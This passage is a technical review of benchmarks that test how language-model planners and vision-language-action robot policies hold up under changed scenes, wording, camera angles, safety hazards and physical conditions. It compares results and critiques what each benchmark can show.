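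Here the tester changes the state and position of objects while the instruction stays the same. The mug may be clean or dirty and may already contain coffee, and the sink may be full of other things. A model might first plan to put the mug in the coffee machine, then find that the mug is dirty and add a washing step. It might then find a bottle and a potato in the sink and add steps to clear them out. At every turn the model lists all the remaining steps, but the simulator carries out only the next one. The model then receives images from before and after that step. As in HumanCLAW, the simulator handles walking, reaching and grasping, so clumsy movement can't affect the result.

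The tests varied how much the model learned about each attempted step:

- Without feedback, it had to judge from the images whether the step had worked.
- With minimal feedback, it also received the word "success" or "failure".
- With detailed feedback, it received the reason for a failure, for example that a mug must be in the sink before the robot can clean it.

With minimal feedback, images more than doubled the success rate of all but the weakest models, so the usual plan was not enough. Removing the feedback lowered success rates, and detailed feedback raised them for every model. Some models, including Qwen3-VL, did at least as well with detailed feedback and no images as with images and minimal feedback. For the strongest models, images still helped more than detailed error messages.

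*AsgardBench*, Microsoft's web summary of the work, reports three weaknesses in the models. They had trouble with small visual differences in cluttered scenes, such as whether an object was clean or dirty, or on or off. They lost track of what they had already done. And they often failed to change their plans in time in response to what they could see. The weaker models tended to repeat the same action or short series of actions until the test stopped them, while the stronger ones more often ran out of steps.

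Varying the feedback can only partly show whether an improvement comes from better perception, memory or planning, although Microsoft says it can distinguish them. The message "cannot pick up egg as it is not visible" makes up for poor perception, but the message about the sink gives a rule of the simulator. A person can rinse a mug while holding it under the tap, so a model that tries this has not necessarily planned badly. Because detailed feedback contains both kinds of message, we can't tell from a higher score which kind helped. Testing visibility messages and rule messages in separate conditions would distinguish their effects better.

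The simulator shows a held object floating at the bottom of the picture, so Tupini and colleagues added a translucent hand around it. Without the hand, every model did worse, and one concluded that the mug it was holding stood on the table. An error like this looks like bad planning in the record of actions, but the model had misread the picture. Success rates also fell when the models were no longer shown the image from before the last step. The models could write notes to themselves as memory for the next turn, but removing the notes had mixed effects. Better memory might still help, since the instructions for writing the notes were very simple.

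These comparisons show what the models depend on, not how much their performance drops in unfamiliar conditions. A dirty mug may be no rarer in a model's training data than a clean one. The two cases differ in whether the model's original plan still works.

### Following the usual script against the evidence

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planning with a small, physical wheeled robot without arms. A language model had to direct the robot to deliver butter to someone in the building. The model could tell it to drive to a point on a map, take a photograph, wait or send a message, and the robot's own software avoided obstacles. Six models from 2025 each attempted six tasks five times. Three people who did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand attempted the same tasks by remote control with the same tools. They succeeded in 95% of their attempts, while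 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40%.

Gemini succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts, giving a 95% interval of 23% to 59%. The gap between Gemini and the human operators is much too large to be chance, but the order of the leading models is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.1, in second place, had one fewer success. All six models are now about a year old or older, so the scores don't indicate how a current model would do.

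In one task, the user had left the place marked on the map, and the model was supposed to notice this in the camera image and ask where the person was. The models failed in all 30 attempts, while the human operators always succeeded. In another task, the robot had to wait until the user confirmed having taken the butter. The models succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts. In one failed attempt, Grok 4 announced the delivery and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. People succeeded only 67% of the time, so the requirement was easy to miss.

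In both cases the models followed the normal course of a delivery (drive to the address, announce the arrival, go home) when the situation called for something else. Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to the models' lack of sensitivity to social cues. Poor perception could also explain the first case, if the model did not recognise that the person in the photograph was missing.

Another task limited each drive to four metres, so the model had to split a long route into stages. Most models chose points along a straight line to the target, even where walls were in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of five attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because repeated failures happened to push the robot around the corner. The success rate alone would have suggested that the model could plan the route well.

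GPT-5 failed all five attempts at that task. However, in *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 drew a valid route in all 300 attempts across three maps made of text characters, with "#" for an obstacle and "." for free space. Its trouble with the wheeled robot therefore probably came from reading a picture of a map, or from relating the map to the robot's position, rather than from finding routes.

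Han and colleagues then made the layout partly unknown by marking some squares with "?". On one of these maps, the goal lay behind unknown squares. An answer counted as correct if it assumed that one of them was passable and drew a route through it, or if it assumed that they were blocked and reported that no route existed. GPT-5 answered correctly in 93% of attempts, and some of its failures included forbidden diagonal moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in 56% of attempts, compared with 66% to 93% on the fully known maps. Its errors included routes through obstacles and damaged copies of the map.

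GPT-4o was right in 80% of attempts on the easiest known map and in none on the two harder ones. Each percentage comes from 100 attempts at a single map, so it measures how consistently a model handles that map and is weak evidence of how well it handles maps in general.

### Hazards that the robot creates itself

Instructions rarely mention safety, so a planner has to add precautions itself. *IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, tests this with household tasks in a simulator. They made the tasks less familiar by adding hazards, such as a bottle of oil on the stove. Other hazards arise from the robot's own actions. For example, a robot that turns on a burner has to turn it off again. The benchmark contains 161 scenarios with 388 hazards.

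Many safety tests check only the final state of the scene. If a robot put an apple on a stained plate and then wiped the plate, such a test would pass the plan because the plate ends up clean, even though the apple touched the stains. IS-Bench gives each hazard a safety condition and a trigger. The program checks the condition just before a risky step if the precaution belongs before it, or checks that a later step satisfies the condition if the precaution belongs afterwards. In the mug chore, the robot would have to move a power strip away from the sink before turning on the tap, and turn off the tap after rinsing.

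The models received three kinds of reminder: a general instruction to consider hazards, an instruction to list the risks before planning, and an explicit statement of the safety conditions. The table shows the results for two models in percent. The last two columns count only precautions that the model's own steps had made necessary.

| Model and reminder | Task completed | Completed safely | Precautions taken before a risky step | Precautions taken after one |
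|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general | 81.3 | 33.8 | 16.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o, list the risks | 53.8 | 33.8 | 44.8 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o, explicit conditions | 76.3 | 67.5 | 94.1 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general | 78.8 | 42.5 | 30.3 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, list the risks | 75.0 | 52.5 | 62.9 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, explicit conditions | 66.2 | 58.8 | 100.0 | 89.0 |

With a general reminder, GPT-4o completed four out of five tasks but only one in three safely. Both figures come from the same episodes, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. The models were much better at precautions that belong after a risky step than at those needed before it. Lu and colleagues point out that a model can work out the later precautions from its written record of actions, in which "turn on the stove" suggests "turn off the stove". To move the oil bottle before turning on the stove, the model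 has to find the bottle in the image and connect it with the burner.

Listing the risks made GPT-4o more careful, but it completed so many fewer tasks that its rate of safe completion stayed the same. Explicit conditions doubled that rate. Lu and colleagues infer that the models can follow precautions but often fail to recognise when they are needed. This seems right, though an explicit condition identifies both the hazard and the remedy, so the result can't show whether a model overlooked the bottle or failed to associate it with fire. Drawing boxes around the objects in the images raised the share of risks that models listed beforehand by 13.5 points on average, so perception is probably part of the problem.

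The precaution columns can mislead when read alone, because a model that does very little creates few hazards. With explicit conditions, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B took 100% of the required precautions before risky steps but completed only 1.8% of the tasks. All the models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier.

Han and colleagues tested a related conflict between safety and another of the user's priorities. In a written scenario about a fire, models had to choose which way the user should go. All five models chose the exit in all 100 attempts. In a harder version, the user mentioned that important thesis materials were elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose the exit in only 67 of 100 attempts and sent the user to fetch the documents in 32. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, always chose the exit. Han and colleagues conclude that newer models are not always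 safer. One prompt is enough to support that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the newer model is less safe overall. Different wording might have reversed the result.

### How small losses add up over ten steps

Changes in wording or in the scene may reduce a planner's reliability by only a few points per step, and still ruin many tasks. Suppose a version of the mug chore has ten steps, the planner gets each one right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of completing the task is then

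$$P = p^{10}$$

If a robot has a 0.98 chance of completing each step in a familiar kitchen, and the steps are independent, it has a 0.82 chance of completing a ten-step task. If an unfamiliar kitchen lowers the chance per step to 0.95, the chance of completing the task falls to 0.60. A drop of 3 percentage points per step therefore becomes a drop of 22 points for the whole task. Some tasks in AsgardBench can take more than 100 steps. Tupini and colleagues found lower success rates on longer tasks, though these also tend to contain more surprises.

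However, errors are often not independent. Suppose a planner gets everything wrong in one kitchen out of 20 and everything right in the others. Its reliability per step is also 95%, but it completes 95% of the tasks. Multiplying the scores of separate tests can be just as misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rates on the five partial tasks in Butter-Bench multiply to zero, because it never detected that the user was absent. Yet it completed two of five attempts at the full delivery, which had no four-metre limit and allowed up to ten clarifying questions.

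The formula also leaves out revision. Suppose the planner notices a wrong step with probability *r* and gets one more try, with the same chance of success as before. The reliability of each step becomes

$$p' = p + (1 - p)\,r\,p$$

If *r* is 0.8, then *p'* is 0.996 in the familiar kitchen and 0.988 in the unfamiliar one. Over ten steps, the planner completes 96% and 89% of the tasks, so the unfamiliar kitchen now lowers its completion rate by 7 points instead of 22. A planner that repeats a failed action without noticing the failure has an *r* close to zero and gains almost nothing. Noticing an error also doesn't help if the damage is irreversible, such as when water has already run into a power strip.

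## Robot actions under changed images, wording and layouts

A robot with a good plan for the mug can still fail if someone moves its camera, puts the mug elsewhere or words the request differently. Many tests of such changes are altered versions of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that is nearly solved. LIBERO has 40 tasks in four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In the Object suite, the robot picks one item from a group of groceries and puts it in a basket. In the Goal suite, it performs ten different tasks with the same objects in the same scene. The original LIBERO tests robots on the same tasks they trained on, with only slight changes to the objects' starting positions.

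### Seven changes to a nearly solved benchmark

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the 40 tasks into 10,030 variants, each altered by one of seven perturbation factors. The factors have 21 components in total, and the table describes the main ones. The Colosseum (2024) had done something similar in another simulator.

| Factor | What changes |
|---|---|
| Camera | Its distance (up to double), its position around the scene (by 15° to 75°) or its direction (by 2° to 10°) |
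| Robot start | The arm's joint angles at the beginning |
| Wording | Irrelevant additions, descriptions instead of names, or more complicated reasoning |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows |
| Background | The textures of the room and the work surface |
| Noise | Several kinds of blur, fog, or distortion as if through textured glass |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a new position for the target |

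A program generated 500 variants for each suite and factor, 14,000 in all. Fei and colleagues then ran several VLAs on them and removed the variants that all or most of the models solved. Removing these easier variants could make the models look more fragile than they are, but the effect seems small. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger VLAs, scored 59.7% on camera variants before the selection and 56.4% after it. Its score under changed light rose from 85.8% to 88.7%.

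The benchmark also sorts the variants into five levels, from those that all four reference models solved (level 1) to those that none of them solved (level 5). The levels are based on these models' results rather than the physical size of the changes, so the models' average score has to fall from 100% at level 1 to 0% at level 5.

The next table gives success rates in percent for models whose fine-tuning used only ordinary LIBERO demonstrations.

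| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout | Robot start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 23.0 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 | 3.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 1.8 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 21.2 | 31.9 | 46.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 58.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 68.9 | 6.0 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 68.8 | 21.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 31.9 |
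| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 69.9 | 38.7 |

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose reduced performance the most. *RoboSeed* also reports that some factors were more severe than others in its own LIBERO-Plus results.

### Why a moved camera does so much harm

The best-known result from LIBERO-Plus is that success rates fell from about 95% to below 30% under "modest" changes. When the camera was moved, three of the six models that started above 90% fell that far: π0, UniVLA and the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera. Of all ten models, six scored below 14% with the moved camera and the other four scored between 55% and 65%. "Modest" also understates the camera change, which was as much as 75° around the scene, compared with a turn of at most 10° in RoboCasa-Shift.

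LIBERO-Plus changes the position of only the external camera. A wrist camera is attached to the gripper, so its close-up of the mug stays much the same. This probably explains most of the 46-point gap between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT in the table. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera's image, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. Success fell to nearly zero when both images were black.

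π0's collapse may have had another cause. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better Than VLAs?*, ran π0 on the same benchmark and got 61.0% with a moved camera, where Fei and colleagues had got 13.8%. On the unchanged tasks, the two teams' figures were only three points apart (91.3% and 94.2%). Zhang and colleagues used the version of π0 written in the programming framework JAX, and they mention a known performance gap between it and the PyTorch version. They do not establish that this caused the difference. Still, the 13.8% can't be taken as a fact about VLAs, or even about π0, when a second team's score is more than four times as high.

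In a real kitchen, several things usually change at once. Changing the background lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by about 11 points when the camera was in its usual place, but by about 20 points (from 57.3% to 37.7%) when the camera had already been moved. Testing each factor separately would miss this larger drop.

### Telling tolerance of rewording from ignoring it

Rewording the instructions lowered the ten models' scores by 25.3 points on average in the first round of tests, the second-smallest drop among the seven types of change. Fei and colleagues suspected that the models were ignoring the new wording rather than coping with it, so they ran two more experiments.

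In the first test, OpenVLA-OFT received no instruction and did about as well as before in the Object suite. The second test changed the goal. For example, a scene that normally came with "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket" now came with a request for the butter, which was also there. Success fell to nearly zero, and in nearly all of the recorded cases the arm fetched the object from the scene's original task, such as the soup.

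The mug task shows why the goal has to change. Suppose a mug and a plate are by the sink, and the robot has trained in this scene only to put the mug away.

| Instruction | A robot that follows the wording | A robot that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| "Wash out the mug and put it in the cupboard" | puts the mug away | puts the mug away |
| No instruction | has no way to know the task | puts the mug away |
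| "Rinse the plate and put it in the cupboard" | puts the plate away | puts the mug away |

A tester can't distinguish the two robots just by rewording the request. The tester also has to record which object the robot moved, not just whether it succeeded, because a robot that understood the request could still fail by dropping the plate.

Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions "completely" is too strong, as their results for each suite show. In the Object suite, each arrangement of groceries goes with one target during training, so a model can work out the task from the image. The ten tasks in the Goal suite share a scene, so a model that ignored the instruction would succeed in only about one attempt in ten. OpenVLA scores above 90% there with the original wording, so it must be using the instruction. Rewording also lowered success far more in this suite.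 OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% with reworded instructions in the Object suite but 53.2% in the Goal suite, and nine of the ten models showed a gap in the same direction.

(Fei and colleagues report that removing the instruction caused a significant drop only in the Long suite. It is hard to see how a model without an instruction could choose correctly among ten tasks in one scene, so this doesn't fit well with the Goal results.)

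Some of the rewording was also very odd. One variant called the plate "the flat surface used for holding food". A model could fail on this wording and still follow instructions phrased the way people usually talk.

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) provides further evidence that VLAs do not completely ignore instructions. It tested seven policies in 93,800 rollouts, and distractor instructions nearly eliminated success for two of them, which would not have happened if those two ignored language. The most plausible reading of the evidence so far is that many fine-tuned VLAs use the instruction to choose among the tasks they have learned, but rely on it little when the scene already determines the task.

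### Moving the object and keeping the camera still

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, also altered LIBERO, but they put more weight on what the robot has to do. They made five kinds of change:

- The object gets a new colour, texture or size.
- The objects start in a different region of the scene.
- The instruction is a paraphrase, such as "grab" instead of "pick up".
- The task itself has a new target or action, but every object and action in it appeared somewhere in training.
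- A different one of LIBERO's five environments surrounds the task.

Each model attempted each task 50 times. The table shows the success rates in percent for one task from the Goal suite, putting a bowl on the stove.

| Model | Unchanged | Object's look | Position | Paraphrase | New task | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 94 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| π0 | 98 | 97 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
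| π0.5 | 98 | 96 | 0 | 98 | 4 | 78 |

The paper's headline result is that success falls from over 90% to 0.0%. In this suite, OpenVLA and π0 fell that far when positions or tasks changed, but not when the instructions were paraphrased or the object looked different. π0.5 averaged 38% across the suite with changed positions, but that average is misleading because the model scored between 88% and 98% on three tasks and 0% on five others.

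Success also depends on how far the object moves. In a separate test, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once an object had moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 kept some success up to 0.4. Zhou and colleagues call such variations small, but if the units are metres, as is usual in this simulator, 0.2 is about the length of a hand. That is a normal distance for a mug to move from one day to the next.

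The researchers also tested the robot on tasks that no longer made sense. In one scene, it had learned to put salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm followed the same path and tried to pick up the soup. When the instruction was "xxx", it still put the dressing in the basket. Its trajectory was nearly the same when they removed the target object. In another scene, the robot could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

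Later benchmarks vary more objects or tasks. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) counts 40 tasks and 77 objects in LIBERO-PRO, 10,030 tasks and 911 objects in LIBERO-Plus, and 600 tasks and 96 objects in LIBERO-X, another robustness benchmark from 2026. The 10,030 tasks in LIBERO-Plus are all variants of the same 40 tasks, so they cover many conditions but few skills.

### Memorised movements or misjudged positions

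Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to memorisation. They argue that a robot which uses its cameras to find an object will move differently when the object is somewhere else or missing. Because the robots they tested moved in nearly the same way, they conclude that the models were repeating movements from training and did not understand the task or perceive the scene.

*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) offers a different explanation for why robots fail when the camera has been moved. It argues that a new camera angle distorts the model's internal representation of where things are, while the part that turns positions into movements still works. If so, correcting the representation should restore success without teaching the robot new movements. The paper reports that a light adaptation of this kind recovers much of the lost performance.

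In their simplest forms, the two explanations make opposite predictions.

| Change | If the robot replays a stored movement | If it misjudges positions in unfamiliar views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera moves and the objects stay | success | failure | six of ten models below 14% |
| The object moves and the camera stays | failure | success | 0% for OpenVLA and π0 in the Goal suite |
| The goal changes and everything else stays | failure, with the old task carried out | success | close to 0%, usually with the old task carried out |

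Moving the camera doesn't move the mug, so a robot that replayed its old movement without looking would still pick it up. The collapse with a moved camera is therefore evidence against memorisation in this strict sense, although many people cite it as proof of memorisation. The test with black images supports the same conclusion, because a robot that didn't use its cameras would have done just as well with black images.

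Misjudged positions can't explain all the failures either. When Zhou and colleagues moved the bowl but not the camera, the view was familiar, yet two of the three models failed every time.

A weaker form of the memorisation theory fits all three rows. The model may have learned which movement goes with which image, without representing the bowl's position separately. A new camera angle would then produce an image unlike those in training. Moving the bowl in a familiar kitchen would produce an image that still resembles the old one, so the model would repeat the old movement. LIBERO's demonstrations would make this kind of learning more likely, because each object starts in almost the same place every time. A model can fit such data about equally well by locating the bowl or by learning where bowls go in that scene.

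Fei and colleagues replayed the movements from the original demonstrations in scenes with changes such as new cameras, lights and textures, and kept the runs that still succeeded. They then fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 of these recordings, and its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Because the training contained new images but essentially no new movements, the earlier failures can't have been due to missing motor skills. They must have come from how the model turned images into movements.

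This result and the light adaptation both support the idea that the camera problem can be repaired, but neither refutes the weaker memorisation theory. The bowl is still in its usual place after the repair, so the model may only have learned to match more images to the same movement. To check, a tester could repair the model for a new camera angle using scenes with the bowl in its usual place, and then move the bowl.

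On the current evidence, the two sides are mostly explaining different failures.

### Whether training on changed scenes spoils the test

If a developer trains a model on altered scenes, its LIBERO-Plus score no longer fully tests how it performs in unfamiliar conditions. In the retraining experiment, the new camera angles used in training differed from those in the test by 5°. The 92.8% result is evidence that the model can handle many camera angles after training on similar ones, but a buyer can't use it to predict how the model will perform with a camera position unlike any in the training data.

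The training data in the same experiment included no changed starting poses or displaced targets. Success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Success on layout variants rose from 68.7% to 77.6%, but these include extra objects as well as displaced targets. The benchmark's summary doesn't separate the two, so the gain may have come entirely from the extra objects.

*An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports that a single design scored 80.2% on LIBERO-Plus after training on the original data and 91.8% after training on altered data. The paper states that the second score does not measure zero-shot robustness. Other leaderboards may list both kinds of score side by side, and the difference of nearly 12 points is larger than most gaps between the leading models.

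Training on some changes can still help with others. *PICA-WAM* (2026) trained a model on altered images and measured how far visual changes made it drift. The drift fell by 42% (from 16.1 to 9.4 mm) for families of change included in training and by 32% (from 16.4 to 11.2 mm) for families left out. Most of the benefit therefore carried over, at least among changes in appearance. Leaving whole families of change out of training is a much better test than shifting the camera by a few degrees.

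### Newer models and models that predict images

Some newer designs start from a model that generates video instead of a VLM. They are called world-action models. A VLA chooses an action $a_t$ from the current state $h_t$, with probability $p(a_t \mid h_t)$. A world-action model also predicts the next state, either together with the action or before it. In the second case, the two steps are

$$p(h_{t+1} \mid h_t) \cdot g(a_t \mid h_t, h_{t+1})$$

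For the mug, the model would first predict an image of the gripper around the handle and then work out the movement that leads there. As Zhang and colleagues describe the case for this design, a world-action model should need less robot data to become robust, because web video contains many examples of how things move, whereas most VLMs learned from still images.

They compared the two families on LIBERO-Plus and on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, their own benchmark for a two-armed robot. The last column averages all seven factors, including the starting pose.

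| Benchmark and model | Family | Unchanged | Camera | Wording | Light | Noise | Layout | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus: π0.5 | VLA | 96.9 | 75.4 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| LIBERO-Plus: X-VLA | VLA | 98.1 | 23.4 | 75.7 | 88.2 | 62.7 | 71.8 | 71.4 |
| LIBERO-Plus: Cosmos-Policy | world-action | 98.5 | 75.8 | 81.7 | 96.5 | 92.7 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| RoboTwin: π0.5 | VLA | 78.4 | 45.6 | 74.4 | 49.6 | 64.9 | 56.8 | 58.6 |
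| RoboTwin: X-VLA | VLA | 65.6 | 23.2 | 64.4 | 63.1 | 49.7 | 34.8 | 53.1 |
| RoboTwin: LingBot-VA | world-action | 92.1 | 28.9 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 80.9 | 87.9 | 74.2 |

On LIBERO-Plus, the best models now lose little to changed light or noise, but the loss depends on the benchmark as well as the model. π0.5 lost nothing to changed light on LIBERO-Plus but 29 points on RoboTwin. Almost all models still do badly when the camera moves. LingBot-VA lost 63 points to a moved camera but only 5 to rewording. *PICA-WAM* reports a similar result for another world-action model, Fast-WAM, which fell from 97.6% to 16.4%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall but states that its method does not by itself solve changes of viewpoint.

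Zhang and colleagues interpret LingBot-VA's lead of almost 16 points over π0.5 on RoboTwin as an advantage of world-action models, but LingBot-VA was already nearly 14 points ahead before the test conditions changed. Its success rate then fell by an average of 17.9 points, compared with 19.8 for π0.5. X-VLA, the weakest model in the RoboTwin comparison, kept 81% of its original success rate, the same share as LingBot-VA. The team fine-tuned π0.5 for RoboTwin themselves but used released versions of the other models.

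The evidence about training data is more persuasive. Cosmos-Policy had no general training on robot data before it was fine-tuned for the tasks, while π0.5 had trained on recordings from many robots and on web data. Cosmos-Policy still came within four points of π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus. Video pretraining may therefore replace some robot data, even if it doesn't produce a more robust model.

Comparisons between finished models can't isolate the effect of predicting images, because the models also differ in data, size and training. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) added image prediction to one VLA in four ways. All four versions beat the same model without it on both LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, although some did up to 2.9% worse with reworded instructions. This is better evidence that predicting images helps, but it doesn't show that a model built on video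 generation is the best choice. *OpenWAM* (2026), which presents a world-action model, found that VLAs generalised better out of distribution, including on RoboTwin's randomised scenes and one part of RoboDojo, while world-action models fitted familiar conditions better. It also found that enough varied training data could make up for either weakness.

The choice of pretrained network can matter as much as the method. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared a new method with a baseline on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus variants. With the Ovis-U1 network, the new method solved 71 camera variants that the baseline failed, and the baseline solved 9 that the new method failed. With the Wan network, the counts were 31 and 28, which is no clear difference.

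Even the scores of a single model vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues report 82.2% for Cosmos-Policy on LIBERO-Plus, but *ResWAM* (2026) reports 71.5%. This gap of almost 11 points is three times the difference between Cosmos-Policy and π0.5 in the table. Until someone explains the gap, rankings of the two families on this benchmark mean little.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* makes the most ambitious claim for world-action models. It reports that, in tests on real robots, its model DreamZero generalised to new tasks and environments more than twice as well as leading VLAs. Zhang and colleagues left DreamZero out of their comparison because retraining it was too expensive, so their results do not test this claim.

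World-action models are also slow. π0.5 takes 63 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions, and the world-action models that Zhang and colleagues timed take at least 4.8 times as long. LingBot-VA took 5.2 seconds per chunk with the settings used for RoboTwin. It takes about half a second with the faster settings meant for real robots, but its good robustness scores came from the slower settings, and the comparison has none for the faster ones.

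## Robot actions under changed bodies, contacts and forces

A robot can pass a stress test that changes only the cameras, lighting or textures by matching movements it already knows to the new images, because the correct movement stays the same. A heavier mug, a weaker motor or a different floor changes which movement works, often without changing the image.

### A different starting pose

Policies on LIBERO usually output displacements of the hand, such as 2 cm forward. If the hand starts 5 cm further left than in training and the policy repeats the displacements it learned for reaching a mug, the gripper closes 5 cm to the left of the mug.

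Changes to the robot's starting pose were among the most harmful in LIBERO-Plus, and displacing its base also lowered success in RoboCasa-Shift. Some VLAs perform much better than others from changed starting poses. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 68.4% on the starting-pose variants of LIBERO-Plus without training on altered scenes, compared with 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT, although the two models' overall scores are almost equal.

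*SIMPLE* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests humanoid robots in simulation. Its hardest level changes the positions of both the robot and the objects. On a task that combines moving and picking something up, π0.5 scored 5 when the materials and lighting were new, and 1 when the positions were new too. The world-action model DreamZero scored 10 in both conditions. The scores appear to be successes out of ten, so only the larger differences mean much.

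### Forces and weights the camera cannot show

*RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on LIBERO under eleven physical shifts that are not visible in the images before the robot moves. In one, the arm carries out only half of every commanded movement. Others delay the commands, weaken a joint or pull on the gripper with 35 newtons (the weight of about 3.6 kg) once it holds something. The policies' average success rate was 27.8%.

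The team argues that the policy's plan is usually still right in such cases and only the commands are wrong. To test this, they left the policies alone and corrected the commands. A separate network, trained on the unchanged robot, takes the motion that actually happened and computes which command would normally have produced it. In the simplest case, this value ν is related to the command x by

$$\nu = a x + b$$

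where a and b describe the changed robot. If the robot gets a command to move 4 cm and moves 2 cm, a is 0.5 and b is 0. To get a planned movement p, the program then sends (p − b)/a, which is 8 cm. (The full method makes smaller corrections when it is unsure of a and b.) The table gives success rates in percent before and after the correction.

| Policy | Eleven physical shifts | Objects 100 times heavier | One push to the gripper |
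|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 25.1 → 73.2 | 58.0 → 76.5 | 45.0 → 57.1 |
| Fast-WAM | 23.5 → 51.9 | 55.3 → 64.5 | 40.5 → 46.0 |
| π0 | 28.8 → 55.7 | 60.3 → 73.8 | 28.5 → 34.8 |
| π0.5 | 35.0 → 71.2 | 63.0 → 72.0 | 38.5 → 50.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 26.8 → 62.3 | 58.5 → 75.0 | 17.0 → 19.8 |

The large gains in the first column support the argument, since the correction does not change the plan. The correction helps less after a single push, probably because a push leaves no lasting change in the robot to estimate. The policy only has to continue from an unfamiliar position.

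Some of the failures with a weak arm occurred because the policy ran out of time. The policy gets new images after each chunk, so it could keep going until the arm reaches the mug. In two example episodes, one with the 35-newton load and one with a weakened joint, the uncorrected policy was still working when it reached the limit of 280 or 520 steps, while the corrected one finished in 167 and 217. Running the same episodes with a longer limit would show how many of the failed attempts only needed more time.

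LIBERO's objects are far too light, so making them 100 times heavier is less extreme than it sounds. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, points out that the simulator gives every object a tenth of the density of water. A white mug weighs 16.5 grams in the simulator, so 100 times that is 1.65 kg, several times the weight of a real mug.

### Lifting a full mug like an empty one

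Sometimes a robot can see why an object is heavier, as when a mug is full of coffee. Xu added visible coffee or soup, and the weight of the liquid, to open mugs and bowls in ten LIBERO tasks. Success rates fell for all six VLAs tested, most for π0-FAST (from 93% to 74%) and π0.5 (from 90% to 77%). In one example, the white mug, which now weighed 186 grams, fell from π0.5's gripper.

A policy that used the visible coffee might lift more carefully from the start. To check, Xu compared the ten commands that follow the grasp in the two conditions:

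$$R = \frac{\bar d_{OX}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar d_{OO} + \bar d_{XX}\right)}$$

R is the average difference between an attempt with the original object and one with the full object, divided by the average difference between attempts within the same condition. If R is close to 1, the coffee changes the lift no more than repeating the same condition does. For four of the six models, R for the vertical movement was between 0.98 and 1.07. π0-FAST (1.33) and VLA-JEPA (1.15) changed their lift, but they lifted the full object faster, whereas people lift heavy things more slowly.

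These tasks had no mug that looked full but kept its original weight, so the drop in success could come from the unfamiliar look as well as the weight. Xu's tests with closed containers show how much such a control matters. SmolVLA's success fell from 71% to 12% when the container was heavier and the instruction called it, for example, a "full carton of milk". Success fell nearly as much when the weight was unchanged and the instruction said "carton of milk" or "empty carton of milk". Across all six models, success was at most 8 percentage points lower in the full condition than in the "empty" one.

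The models' failure to adapt is unsurprising because weight in LIBERO depends only on size, so the demonstrations contain no example in which a full mug needs a different lift from an empty one. The ten commands also test only whether a model anticipates the weight. The model might still adjust once the arm sags.

### Thirteen changes at once

*RoboTwin-Phys* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) varies 13 attributes across 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. It draws new values for each episode, such as an object mass between one-eighth and four times the usual mass and a friction coefficient between 0.01 and 1.25. A scripted expert then attempts the task, and the benchmark drops the episode if the expert fails. This check is useful because a policy could otherwise lose points for failing to hold a mug too slippery for any gripper. But the expert may have information that a policy lacks,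 so a task the expert can complete may still be impossible from camera images.

Five models scored between 77% and 93% when only appearance and layout varied. When the 13 attributes varied as well, their scores fell by 45 to 55 points, to between 32% and 44%. Zhang, Ye and colleagues conclude that physical variation exposes a weakness that current benchmarks largely miss.

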